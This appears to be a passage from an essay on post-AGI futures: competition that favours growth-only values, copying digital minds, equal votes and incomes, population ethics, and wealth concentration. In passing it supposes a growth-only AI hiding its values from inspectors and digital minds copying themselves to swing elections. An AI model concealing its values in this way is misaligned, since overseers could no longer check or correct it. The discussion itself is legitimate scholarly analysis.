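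The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use the same method, and both would win.

The Gardeners would not have to copy the Expanders exactly. If they spent a tenth of their growth for the first century and nothing more until growth ended, they would lose only about a third of a percentage point. But a plan to save for a thousand years is of little use to people who want to hear music in their own lifetimes, and their descendants might forget what the savings were for.

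Carlsmith lists several ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Burning what others would keep. Suppose that using up a star system as fuel lets its owner claim, on average, half a system more at the frontier. Someone who wants to live in star systems would lose by this exchange, but someone who only wants to expand would make it every time.
- Moral limits. Some people refuse to lie, steal or break promises, even to win.
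- Harmful methods. The most competitive economy might depend on suffering or tyranny, so copying it would create what the copiers hoped to prevent. Liberal societies have competed well, but Carlsmith points out that the evidence covers only about a century.
- Something fragile to protect. A group that has to keep human bodies alive can be easier to threaten than one that doesn't.
- Concern about successors. It takes effort to make sure that new AIs share their makers' values, and a group that doesn't care can skip it.
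- Persuasion. Some values may spread more easily than others, whether or not the arguments for them are better.
- Haste. People who stop to think about what they want may arrive after people who don't.

One can always invent a rival with some advantage over a given set of values. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his task a little too easy, because the rival he describes may never exist. Growth-only values are therefore a serious danger only if somebody creates them deliberately or competition tends to produce them.

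### How a frontier selects its settlers

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how minds that only work could outcompete minds that spend time on enjoyment. The winners might not be conscious. He thought that preventing this might require a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, to control evolution.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models space colonization. Colonists send out "seeds", which settle a star or another rich site, build an economy there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty sites, so each goes to whoever arrives first. If colonists have different values and pass them on, the slower ones fall behind, and eventually most settlers at the front are those who value whatever keeps them there. Competition makes them take such large risks that, on average, only one seed from each site survives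 to settle another. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Carlsmith cites this paper as an example of a race that everyone would like to stop. That description fits the early settlers better than the later ones. If Ben and Chloe are racing reluctantly, they can agree to slow down, but after thousands of generations of selection, the people at the front may be people who would refuse.

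However, the frontier is only a thin shell around the settled region, and Hanson is more hopeful in his later chapter about life behind it. A colony can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a few settlers at sites far behind the front. Those settlers can develop the area, and Hanson assumes that defending a site takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Life in most of the settled universe would then depend on what they happened to want. Even at the front, he thinks, people could find value and happiness in hard lives. He gives a chance of at least 5% that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, so other outcomes remain quite possible.

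Selection also requires a speed difference large enough to matter. A ship with instructions to build gardens on arrival need not be much heavier than one without them. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a tiny disadvantage would not have unlimited time to build up. A group that insisted on comfortable ships full of living people would be at a much larger disadvantage.

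### Values that competition creates

In a keynote at a December 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Beren Millidge argued that competition can create values as well as destroy them. He was replying to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay in which Scott Alexander fears that competition among many agents will gradually eliminate everything except the pursuit of power.

Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single best plankton has replaced the rest. One reason is that organisms have limited energy, so being good at one thing usually means being worse at another. Another is that when one species becomes common, others gain by evolving to exploit or resist it, and rare species with different strategies do better. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. By the same reasoning, the more common Expanders became, the more others would gain from specialising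 in defeating them.

Millidge also argues that human values came from competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity helps them find better ways to live. Societies later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour. AIs that competed with each other might develop similar values.

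This depends on conditions that Millidge sets out. One is that the same parties meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose the two countries that protect digital workers faced their choice again every year. If one dropped its protections, it would gain 1 that year, but both would earn 2 a year instead of 3 from then on. Cooperating would be worthwhile if, after each year, there were at least an even chance that they would face the choice again. The parties must also have roughly equal power, both benefit from trade, and be able to communicate.

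Millidge admits that AIs may not meet these conditions. Some could become far stronger than the rest. An AI with enough computing power could work out exactly when to betray someone, so it would not need a simple rule against betrayal. AIs that could read each other's minds might cooperate far better than humans do, but they might also merge. Empires have stayed limited partly because rulers have to trust generals and tax collectors, whereas an AI could send copies of itself. Millidge thinks the result might be a singleton whose values appeal to all the minds that joined it. That would be better than conquest, but it might leave little pluralism.

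Millidge's examples also show more about variety than about values. Plankton are diverse, but presumably none of them values anything. Commenters on his talk made the related objection that cooperating out of self-interest is different from caring about someone. A business partner may be reliable for years and leave as soon as a better offer comes. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. Another commenter cited how humans treat animals, which are too weak to demand anything in return. Someone who appears to be Millidge agreed in a reply that competition does not always produce goodness and that AIs might cooperate without including humans.

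The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition must end in uniformity. It is much less reassuring about humans' place in the result, because the cooperation he describes evolved among creatures that needed each other.

### What prevention would cost

If values that favor only growth would otherwise prevail, people can keep those values from arising or limit how fast anyone grows. Some of the possible rules would reduce freedom and variety much more than others.

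| Rule | Freedom lost | Ways of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may create minds that value only growth | Freedom to design minds; freedom of belief, if the rule also covers existing people | Growth-only ones, and perhaps very frugal ones |
| Everyone must give up a tenth of their growth | Control over one's own savings | None outright, but plans that depend on long saving suffer |
| Everyone's share of unclaimed space is fixed in advance | Freedom to keep whatever one reaches first | Those built around conquest or racing |
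| Nobody may settle space | Freedom to leave for new territory | Any that need a world of their own |

The ban on growth-only minds would be hard to define, although it looks like the smallest restriction. A frugal sect that spent a twentieth of its growth would also overtake the Gardeners, in about 3,060 years. To stop it, the authorities would have to forbid thrift too. They would also have to inspect the values of every powerful AI, and a growth-only AI would have good reason to hide its own.

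Taking a tenth of the Expanders' growth would keep the shares at 99% and 1% without forbidding any belief. But if the rule applied to everyone, it would also slow people saving for a good cause, such as creating happy lives later.

People who value tolerance would lose something under any of these rules. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith discusses Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values that will steer the future. He finds parts of it implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. In another essay, he says that pluralism and tolerance are among our own values, so anyone who acts to protect our values has to count the damage to tolerance as a loss.

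Pluralism as defined here is compatible with a narrow ban, because many ways of life can persist even if some are not allowed. A stricter pluralism that excluded no values would defeat itself if one of those values displaced the rest. Whether this would happen depends on facts about growth and defence, so free competition and pluralism can conflict but are not logically incompatible.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restricting competition a good deal, at least from growth-only values, but he has serious doubts about this. Selection acts on companies, ideas and parts of minds as well as on whole civilisations, and people can come to value power for its own sake after pursuing it for other reasons, so preventing such competition may not be possible. Millidge adds that easing competition does not preserve values by itself, because they then drift, mostly in directions nobody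 would choose.

An attempt to control competition could also turn out worse than the competition itself. Carlsmith mentions totalitarian rule and the kind of stagnation that guilds and monopolies cause by keeping newcomers out. He compares the rulers to Cronus, the god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

He is also unsure how bad a growth-only world would be. Its inhabitants would probably have to be extremely intelligent to build ships and defeat rivals, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Their world might have the variety of an ecosystem and much of its suffering. He still thinks the chance of a terrible result is high enough that people should not leave competition unchecked.

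His case for restriction is strongest if territory is still unclaimed, wasting resources helps people reach it first, and conquest is easy. If only the first two are true, dividing up the territory beforehand would remove most of the danger without changing people's values, but the rule would need enforcement at the frontier. In a March 1998 email exchange about his model, Hanson considered the suggestion that other colonists in the same area could enforce it. He replied that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead rises roughly exponentially with their lead. His later chapter adds that a richer and more advanced centre could still overtake early rule-breakers while its economy was growing quickly, but would lose this ability as growth slowed. An agreement on who owns the stars would therefore have to come before the frontier moved out of reach.

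## Freedom to create new minds, equal votes and abundance per person

A treaty that gave every group its own stars would end the race for territory, but a group's population could still outgrow its share. Suppose everyone may create as many children or digital minds as they like, and society guarantees plenty to each of them. If people keep using this freedom, the guarantee must eventually fail, because nobody can reach new resources faster than light.

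### Growth of 1% a year

A population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. In 10,000 years it grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁴³, so today's 8 billion people would become about 1.3 × 10⁵³.

By then, even colonists travelling at the speed of light could have reached only places within 10,000 light years. Near the Sun there are about four stars per thousand cubic light years, and at that density a sphere with this radius would hold about 17 billion stars. The true number is smaller, because much of the sphere lies above or below the galaxy's thin disk, but even 17 billion stars would mean about 8 × 10⁴² people per star. If every star had as much matter as the Sun and people could use all of it, each person would get a little over 100 trillion atoms, roughly the number in one human cell. Digital minds might need much less than humans do, but a human brain has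 something like 100 trillion connections, so a mind of similar complexity would have about one atom per connection.

The volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years its yearly growth rate is about 3/*t*. That is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.03% in year 10,000. If the population grows by 1% a year, the volume per person rises for the first 300 years and falls forever after. The table shows all values relative to year 300.

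| Year | Volume within reach | Population | Volume per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,060 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 296 | 22 million | 0.000013 |
| 10,000 | 37,000 | 8.3 × 10⁴¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |

Slower growth only postpones the decline. With growth of 0.1% a year, the decline would begin around year 3,000. Technology that got a billion times as much out of every star would allow only about 2,100 more years of growth at 1% a year.

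### Small families

The freedom to have children and the guarantee of abundance per person do not contradict each other, because nobody has to use the freedom. Both could last if everyone chose small families, and people in many rich countries already have too few children to keep the population constant.

However, people differ in how many children they want. Suppose 99.9% of the population stays constant while the other 0.1% grows by 1% a year, and all children follow their parents' example. The growing group will be half the population after about 690 years and about 95% of it some 300 years later. By then the total population will be growing almost as fast as if everyone had wanted large families.

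Human children often do not follow their parents' example, which weakens this argument. The growing group would increase by about 35% per 30-year generation, but it would stop growing if about a quarter of its children adopted the majority's habits.

Digital minds offer much less of this protection, because a copy starts with all the preferences of the original. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and electorates. The minds need not care only about growth for this to happen, since a company might copy them by the million just because they are good workers.

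### An income for every copy

In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain that companies might keep copying digital workers until a worker's wage only just covered the cost of running a copy. Humans might not be able to live on that wage.

A universal basic income, often proposed as a response to unemployment caused by AI, fails if copies of digital minds can claim it too. Suppose a country of 100 million humans spends $4 trillion a year on a basic income, or $40,000 each. One million digital minds then acquire an equal claim, and their number doubles every month. After a year there are about 4.1 billion of them, and an equal share of the budget is about $950. A human would starve on that, though a digital mind might live well. Sharing the money according to how much good it does could be even worse for humans, since the sum that supports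 one human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two remedies. People could be required to post a bond large enough to meet a mind's needs before creating it, or the state could issue a limited number of permits. A bond protects the guarantee, because nobody can create a mind without setting aside resources for it. But a billionaire could then create enough minds to populate a small country, while a poor couple could not afford one child. Equal permits would be fairer, though they might not stay that way once people started selling them.

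The paper also uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than any human, and counts fast reproduction as one way for digital minds to become one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses a single mind whose interests outweigh a human's with many ordinary minds whose combined interests do. The objection is fair, but enough ordinary minds can exhaust a basic income whether or not they count as super-beneficiaries.

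If humans and digital minds permanently divide resources between them, both can do well. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because 0.01% would still be far more than they have now.

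Their later paper gives one quadrillionth of all the resources humanity can reach as a possible minimum for each person. Guaranteeing this to the 8 billion people alive today would take only 0.0008% of those resources. If the guarantee also covered everyone born later, it would become impossible to keep once there were more than a quadrillion people. With the population growing 1% a year, that would take about 1,180 years.

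### Votes for copies

Equal votes could fail much sooner than equal incomes, because new minds would only have to swing one election. Suppose 100 million people are about to vote, and 40 million of them support one of two candidates. If one of these supporters is a digital mind and makes 20,000,001 copies of itself, each with a vote, that candidate wins by one vote. If each copy costs a dollar to run on election day, the victory costs about $20 million.

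The other side would soon start copying too. Each side would then make as many copies as it could afford, and the one with more computing power would win. Every mind would still have one vote, but the richest group would control the outcome, which is what equal votes are supposed to prevent. A society therefore has to limit either copying or the votes of copies.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. If Chloe made nine copies of herself, she and the copies would each have a tenth of a vote, so she would gain no influence. Bostrom and Shulman add that if someone mass-produced minds illegally, the law might make the crime less rewarding by limiting those minds' political power.

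One objection is that these rules create unequal classes. After fifty years, the ten Chloes might have different jobs, friends and political opinions, yet each would have a tenth of a vote while her human neighbours had a whole one. Limits on copying also treat digital minds unequally if humans may have children freely. Shulman and Bostrom take the objection seriously, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

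They test a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, society would surely limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, society would change the constitution so that nobody could win elections that way. On this view, a limit on copying is not discrimination if it applies to every mind that can copy itself, whatever that mind is made of.

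This is a good defence of vote-sharing among exact duplicates, since each of the ten Chloes remembers deciding to split her vote. It is weaker for a newly designed mind, which never made that decision. A mind designed by a company might have no vote at all, because the company may have none to share. A fairer rule would give each new mind a full vote after some years, as human children get one, and use permits to limit how many minds anyone may create. This would keep votes equal but restrict the freedom to create minds.

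Another way to protect humans is to choose what the new voters want. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that support humans' rights and property, and so could have full votes without endangering anyone. But like minds designed never to want to leave, they would have agreed only because someone designed them to. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind has no natural preferences, so its makers have to choose some. That is true, but it doesn't make every choice acceptable. In a later paper, they warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" whose members had all consented.

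### Whether digital minds count

These conflicts between humans and machines arise only if some machines have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Bostrom and Shulman think that some could. One of their principles is that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips. They add that it is not obvious whether existing AI systems are conscious. Equal status need not mean equal treatment. For instance, a doctor may give a scarce medicine to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more.

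Pope Leo XIV (2026) took the opposite view in an October address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel no joy or pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity.

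If the Pope is right that machines don't have experiences, they have no claim to votes or incomes, and only the growth of the human population remains a problem. But Bostrom and Shulman would deny that this is true of every possible machine, and nobody has a test to settle the matter.

His argument about responsibility applies whether or not an AI is conscious, since a company could blame its mistakes on either kind. This is a good reason to keep makers and owners liable, but not to deny AI systems all protection, because the law can hold parents liable for damage their child does without denying that the child has rights. People who are unsure whether a machine can suffer could also forbid cruelty to it without giving it a vote. The ban would do humans little harm if the machine could not suffer, whereas giving machines votes might cause humans to lose control of their government.

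### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose everyone agreed on which minds count, and an ideal planner could decide how many to create. Because resources are limited, the planner would still have to choose between fewer people who live very well and more people who live less well.

The repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984, is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living" (quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). Anyone who judges populations only by their total welfare must accept this. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion.

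People who do not add up welfare can be led to the same place by a series of small steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. With invented numbers, the first steps are:

1. Begin with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Add another 10 billion people at 40, without affecting the first group. This seems no worse, because the new people have good lives and nobody has lost anything.
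3. Replace these with 20 billion people at 75. This seems better, because the average rises from 70 to 75 and everyone is now equal.

So 20 billion people with a welfare level of 75 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating the steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better still.

Whether a planner who maximizes total welfare would create such a population depends partly on engineering. Shulman and Bostrom point out that vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare if, as minds get bigger, their welfare rises more slowly than the resources they need. If it rises faster, a few giant minds would produce the most, and their lives might be superb.

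### Arrhenius's theorem

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a theorem that does not require rejecting it. One of the theorem's conditions instead rules out what he calls the very repugnant conclusion, which is worse. This is the claim that, for any number of people with excellent lives and any number with terrible lives, a population made up of the terrible lives and enough barely good ones would be better than a population made up of the excellent lives.

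He showed that no ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- General non-extreme priority: there is some number of people for whom having excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
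- Non-elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is made up for if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of lives with negative welfare such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- Weak quality addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

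Adding up welfare violates the last condition. A thousand lives at a welfare level of 100 total 100,000. A thousand lives at −100 and 200,001 lives at 1 total 100,001, so the second population counts as better. Enough barely good lives could therefore outweigh any amount of suffering.

Maximising average welfare avoids this but violates weak non-sadism. Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 10,000 people at 50 lowers it to about 54.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the one person who suffers than the 10,000 who don't.

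Arrhenius never assumes that the ranking covers every pair of options, so leaving some pairs unranked doesn't avoid his result, though it is a way to avoid Arrow's theorem.

The more promising replies reject one of the conditions. Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that gains to people who are already well off can make up for somebody else's suffering. Priority, the second condition, does assume this, because the one person who loses may already be suffering. Someone who rejects Priority has to say that slightly more pain for that person outweighs giving any number of others excellent lives instead of barely good ones. The proof also assumes that a finite series of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a terrible one, which other philosophers deny.

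A planner might hope to avoid such judgements by following people's own preferences. One natural way to extend the Pareto principle is to call one future better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, gives an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, which shows that this can go round in a circle. Here it is with names for the three possible people:

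| | Hana | Ivo | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2 | 1 | Never exists |
| Future 2 | 1 | Never exists | 2 |
| Future 3 | Never exists | 2 | 1 |

Only Hana exists in both of the first two futures, and she prefers Future 1 to Future 2. Likewise, Jun prefers Future 2 to Future 3, and Ivo prefers Future 3 to Future 1. Sakamoto proves that cycles can still occur even if the rule applies only when all possible people except one prefer a future and the remaining person has no preference against it. The ordinary Pareto principle avoids the problem by comparing only futures that contain the same people, so it cannot help a planner decide how many people to create.

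The planner can still rule out some choices. Egalitarian dominance, for example, forbids creating a population of miserable minds when a happy population of the same size is possible. A society might have to settle the remaining choices by voting on how many minds to create, and only minds that already exist could vote.

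## Free exchange and widely shared abundance

Even if the population stops growing, a rich economy can leave most people with no income. Suppose an economy of 100 people produces $100 million a year, and one person owns the machines that do all the work. Average income is $1 million, but the other 99 people have none.

If the owner keeps the machines running, a tax of 10% on output, shared equally, would give everyone at least $100,000. The owner would still have about 900 times as much as anyone else. Reducing that ratio to ten would require a tax of about 92%. If output then grew tenfold, a 1% tax would pay everyone $100,000, but keeping the ratio at ten would still require a tax of about 92%.

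Total abundance, a guaranteed minimum and limited inequality are therefore separate aims. The goal of abundance includes the guaranteed minimum, while limits on inequality belong to the goal of fair shares and are much harder to combine with economic freedom.

### Nozick's basketball player

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a society cannot preserve a pattern of wealth without constantly interfering in people's lives. His example is the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain:

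1. Start with whatever distribution of wealth you think is fair, such as equal shares.
2. If it is fair, people are entitled to their shares and may spend them as they like.
3. A million fans each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has.
4. Nobody else has a complaint, because they still have everything they had before.
5. Whatever arises from a fair distribution by fair steps is also fair.
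6. The new distribution is therefore fair, although it no longer fits the original pattern.

To restore the pattern, the government would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money away from him. Controlling salaries would not be enough, because even under socialism someone could melt down their possessions to build a machine and trade what it makes. The state would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

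One objection, from a Pomona College page, is that very strict equality is the only pattern that would stop anyone from buying a ticket. This is true of a single season, but a looser rule, such as a limit of ten times the average, would also fail eventually if people could keep getting richer.

Rawls rejected the second step. In his view, people are entitled to what they earn under a system of rules, and those rules include taxes they know about in advance. If the tax on large incomes is 40%, Chamberlain was always going to receive $150,000 of the fans' $250,000 and the public the other $100,000, so the government breaks no promise by collecting its part.

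The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nozick's behalf that a government trying to make the worst-off people as rich as possible must keep changing its rules as the economy changes, and that each change upsets plans people made under the old rules. Rawls accepted that adjustments are always necessary, and they would presumably be more frequent if AI were transforming the economy. The problem is smaller if the government has a looser aim. Weltman (2024), in *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism*, suggests using small yearly taxes to make wealth roughly equal over people's lifetimes rather than at every moment. A steady tax that pays for a minimum needs even fewer changes.

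The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the fourth step. As the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) explains, he thought one reason to limit people's wealth is to limit their power over others. If Chamberlain buys all the apartments in town, people who never went to a game will have to pay whatever rent he asks. Cohen also doubted that fans willing to pay 25 cents to see the game would still want the money to go to Chamberlain if they thought about the class divisions that might follow.

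Nozick thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to stay home voluntarily. A fan who does so misses the game and reduces Chamberlain's fortune by only a millionth, so even fans who dislike inequality have a reason to go. But they could buy tickets and also vote to tax him without contradicting themselves.

Nozick was right that unrestricted exchange is incompatible with a fixed limit on inequality. But he did not show that people are entitled to unrestricted exchange, because he assumes that a fair share comes with no duty to pay tax.

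AGI would also weaken another of Nozick's arguments. He compared taxing people's earnings to making them work for others, since taking what someone produced in an hour is like taking the hour. This comparison hardly applies to an owner whose machines do all the work. Nozick could still say that the state was taking the owner's property, but not the owner's time.

### Wages when machines can do every job

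Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that wages may no longer distribute that output reliably. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models what would happen to wages, assuming that a finite amount of computing power can do any job, including physical ones, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

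Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is essential for continued growth. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

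*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace them. For instance, if replacing a nurse would take computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods a year, the nurse earns $60,000. Supplementary workers whose jobs remain human earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

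Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output. If *H* stays at 100, workers receive half of all income when *Q* is 100, 10% when *Q* is 900, and 1% when *Q* is 9,900, although nobody's pay has fallen.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce more there than they had been adding to the wider economy. But an efficient market would already have made any change that raised output, so total wages cannot be lower. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needed land and energy, it would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise.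 Wages alone could still fall, however, which would hurt workers who own no land.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise several objections to Restrepo's paper. Workers may not be better off under full automation than in today's partly automated economy. Owners might use their political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Growth in computing power could slow, and materials such as rare earths could become the new bottleneck. People also value some services, such as professional sport, because humans provide them. If everyone always spent 5% of their income on human performers, labour's share could not fall below 5%, though most of that money could go to a few stars like Chamberlain.

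### How ownership becomes concentrated

If little income comes from work, its distribution depends mainly on who owns the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Capital used to need workers, so when owners accumulated more of it, its returns fell and wages rose. This check on inequality would disappear if machines no longer needed workers.

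Incomes would then become about as unequal as ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and US wealth at 0.75. Much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which would gain little from automation. For share ownership alone, they estimate a Gini coefficient well above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half hold 1%. The highest coefficient ever recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

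Even people who start with equal wealth can end up with very unequal wealth. Suppose Kofi and Lena each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. Kofi spends 5% of his wealth every year and Lena spends 1%, so his wealth grows by 5% a year and hers by 9%. After 50 years he has about $11.5 million and she has about $74.4 million, which is (1.09/1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.5 times as much. After 100 years she has 42 times as much. From about year 43 she also spends more than he does, although still only 1% of her wealth.

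Kofi has become much richer, so this does not threaten abundance. But Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a prediction that AI would freeze everyone's place in the wealth ranking by giving them all equally good investment advice. The example counts against this prediction, because equal returns freeze the ranking only if people also save at the same rate. Trammell and Patel also doubt that returns would be equal, because small investors cannot buy shares in many of the fastest-growing private companies.

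Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share could fall a long way without approaching zero. For it to approach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. The second requires new machines to always earn enough to satisfy savers, however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% a year. Faster progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner.

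This is a strong objection to treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, and it matters a great deal to people who own nothing, because they would still have wages. It does not close the gap between Kofi and Lena, which comes from how much each of them saves. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay raised a more worrying possibility, that AIs with better information about new kinds of capital would end up owning most of it themselves.

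### What the remedies require

Governments could respond in several ways, which differ in how much power they give the state and how much agreement they need between countries.

| Remedy | What the state must do | International agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on spending, paid out equally | Record what people spend | Some, if people can easily spend abroad |
| Higher tax rates on larger fortunes | Find and value private wealth | A great deal, because capital can move |
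| Public fund that owns shares | Own companies without abusing its influence | Little if it buys the shares; more if it takes them |
| State ownership of all capital | Control all production | Little, unless owners can move their capital away first |
| Tax on land and other natural resources | Separate the value of land from that of buildings | Little on Earth |
| Equal shares in space resources | Stop unauthorised claims | Nearly everyone who can reach space |

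The mildest of these is enough for a guaranteed minimum. Trammell and Patel note that in an economy where capital alone drives growth, a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would not distort people's choices about when to spend. But capital would still become concentrated, because the tax would not help Kofi catch up with Lena.

The government would also have to pay the minimum regularly, because people could lose a single grant or give it away. It would probably have to forbid them from selling future payments, which would restrict freedom of contract, but much less than a cap on wealth would.

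Keeping Kofi and Lena equal takes more effort. If both begin a year with $100, he ends it with $105 and she ends it with $109, so the state must move $2 from her to him. It must do this every year for as long as she saves more. The state could also require her to spend 5% of her wealth each year, as US law requires of charitable foundations. But that would stop people from saving for causes they care about, and some would disguise investment as spending.

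Taxing large fortunes would slow growth, because growth would now depend on saving. Albrecht adds that workers might bear the cost. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the tax takes half their returns, they will fund only machines that earn at least 10%. Fewer machines get built, and workers who still need machines to do their jobs become less productive and earn less. Even a worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people could still save less. The objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages, and becomes much weaker once they earn hardly any.

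Capital would also escape national taxes faster than it does now. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade with a 5% return, and within a year with a 100% return. Owners might also move machines to international waters or space, where no country could tax them.

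Large countries can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened to tax payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But if growth depended only on capital, a tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Public ownership avoids the need to collect a tax every year, and Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. But a public fund must save as well as pay out. Suppose it starts with 20% of all capital and spends as much as Kofi does, while all private owners save as much as Lena. After 50 years, it owns less than 4%. Its payments are still more than eleven times as large as at the start, so it can support a minimum but cannot limit inequality. To keep its 20% share, it could pay out only 1% of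 its wealth a year.

If the state owned everything, it could divide all income equally. Trammell and Patel point out that this would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete with each other using the state's capital. But anyone who seized the government would control the whole economy, so achieving equality this way would make society much less stable against takeover. A fund that holds non-voting shares in many companies is much safer, provided that several independent bodies oversee it.

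One advantage of taxing land is that nobody can move it abroad. But only about 5% of the world's income currently comes from natural resources, and a tax on them cannot raise more than that income. The revenue may be enough to fund a guaranteed minimum in a very rich economy, but it would barely reduce inequality.

Nobody yet owns most of the resources in space, so dividing them equally would take nothing from existing owners. Even Nozick thought that people who claim unowned things must compensate anyone whom the claims leave worse off. But his standard is easy to meet, because it compares people's lives with how they would have gone if everything had stayed unowned. A company that claimed an asteroid would owe little to someone who could never have reached it. Justifying an equal division would therefore require a stronger principle than his.

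It would also need rules about trade. If people could sell their shares, many would probably sell early and cheaply, and ownership would become concentrated again. A common authority could instead lease out the sites and divide the rent equally. But the rent could not pay for a minimum until space resources earned a substantial income.

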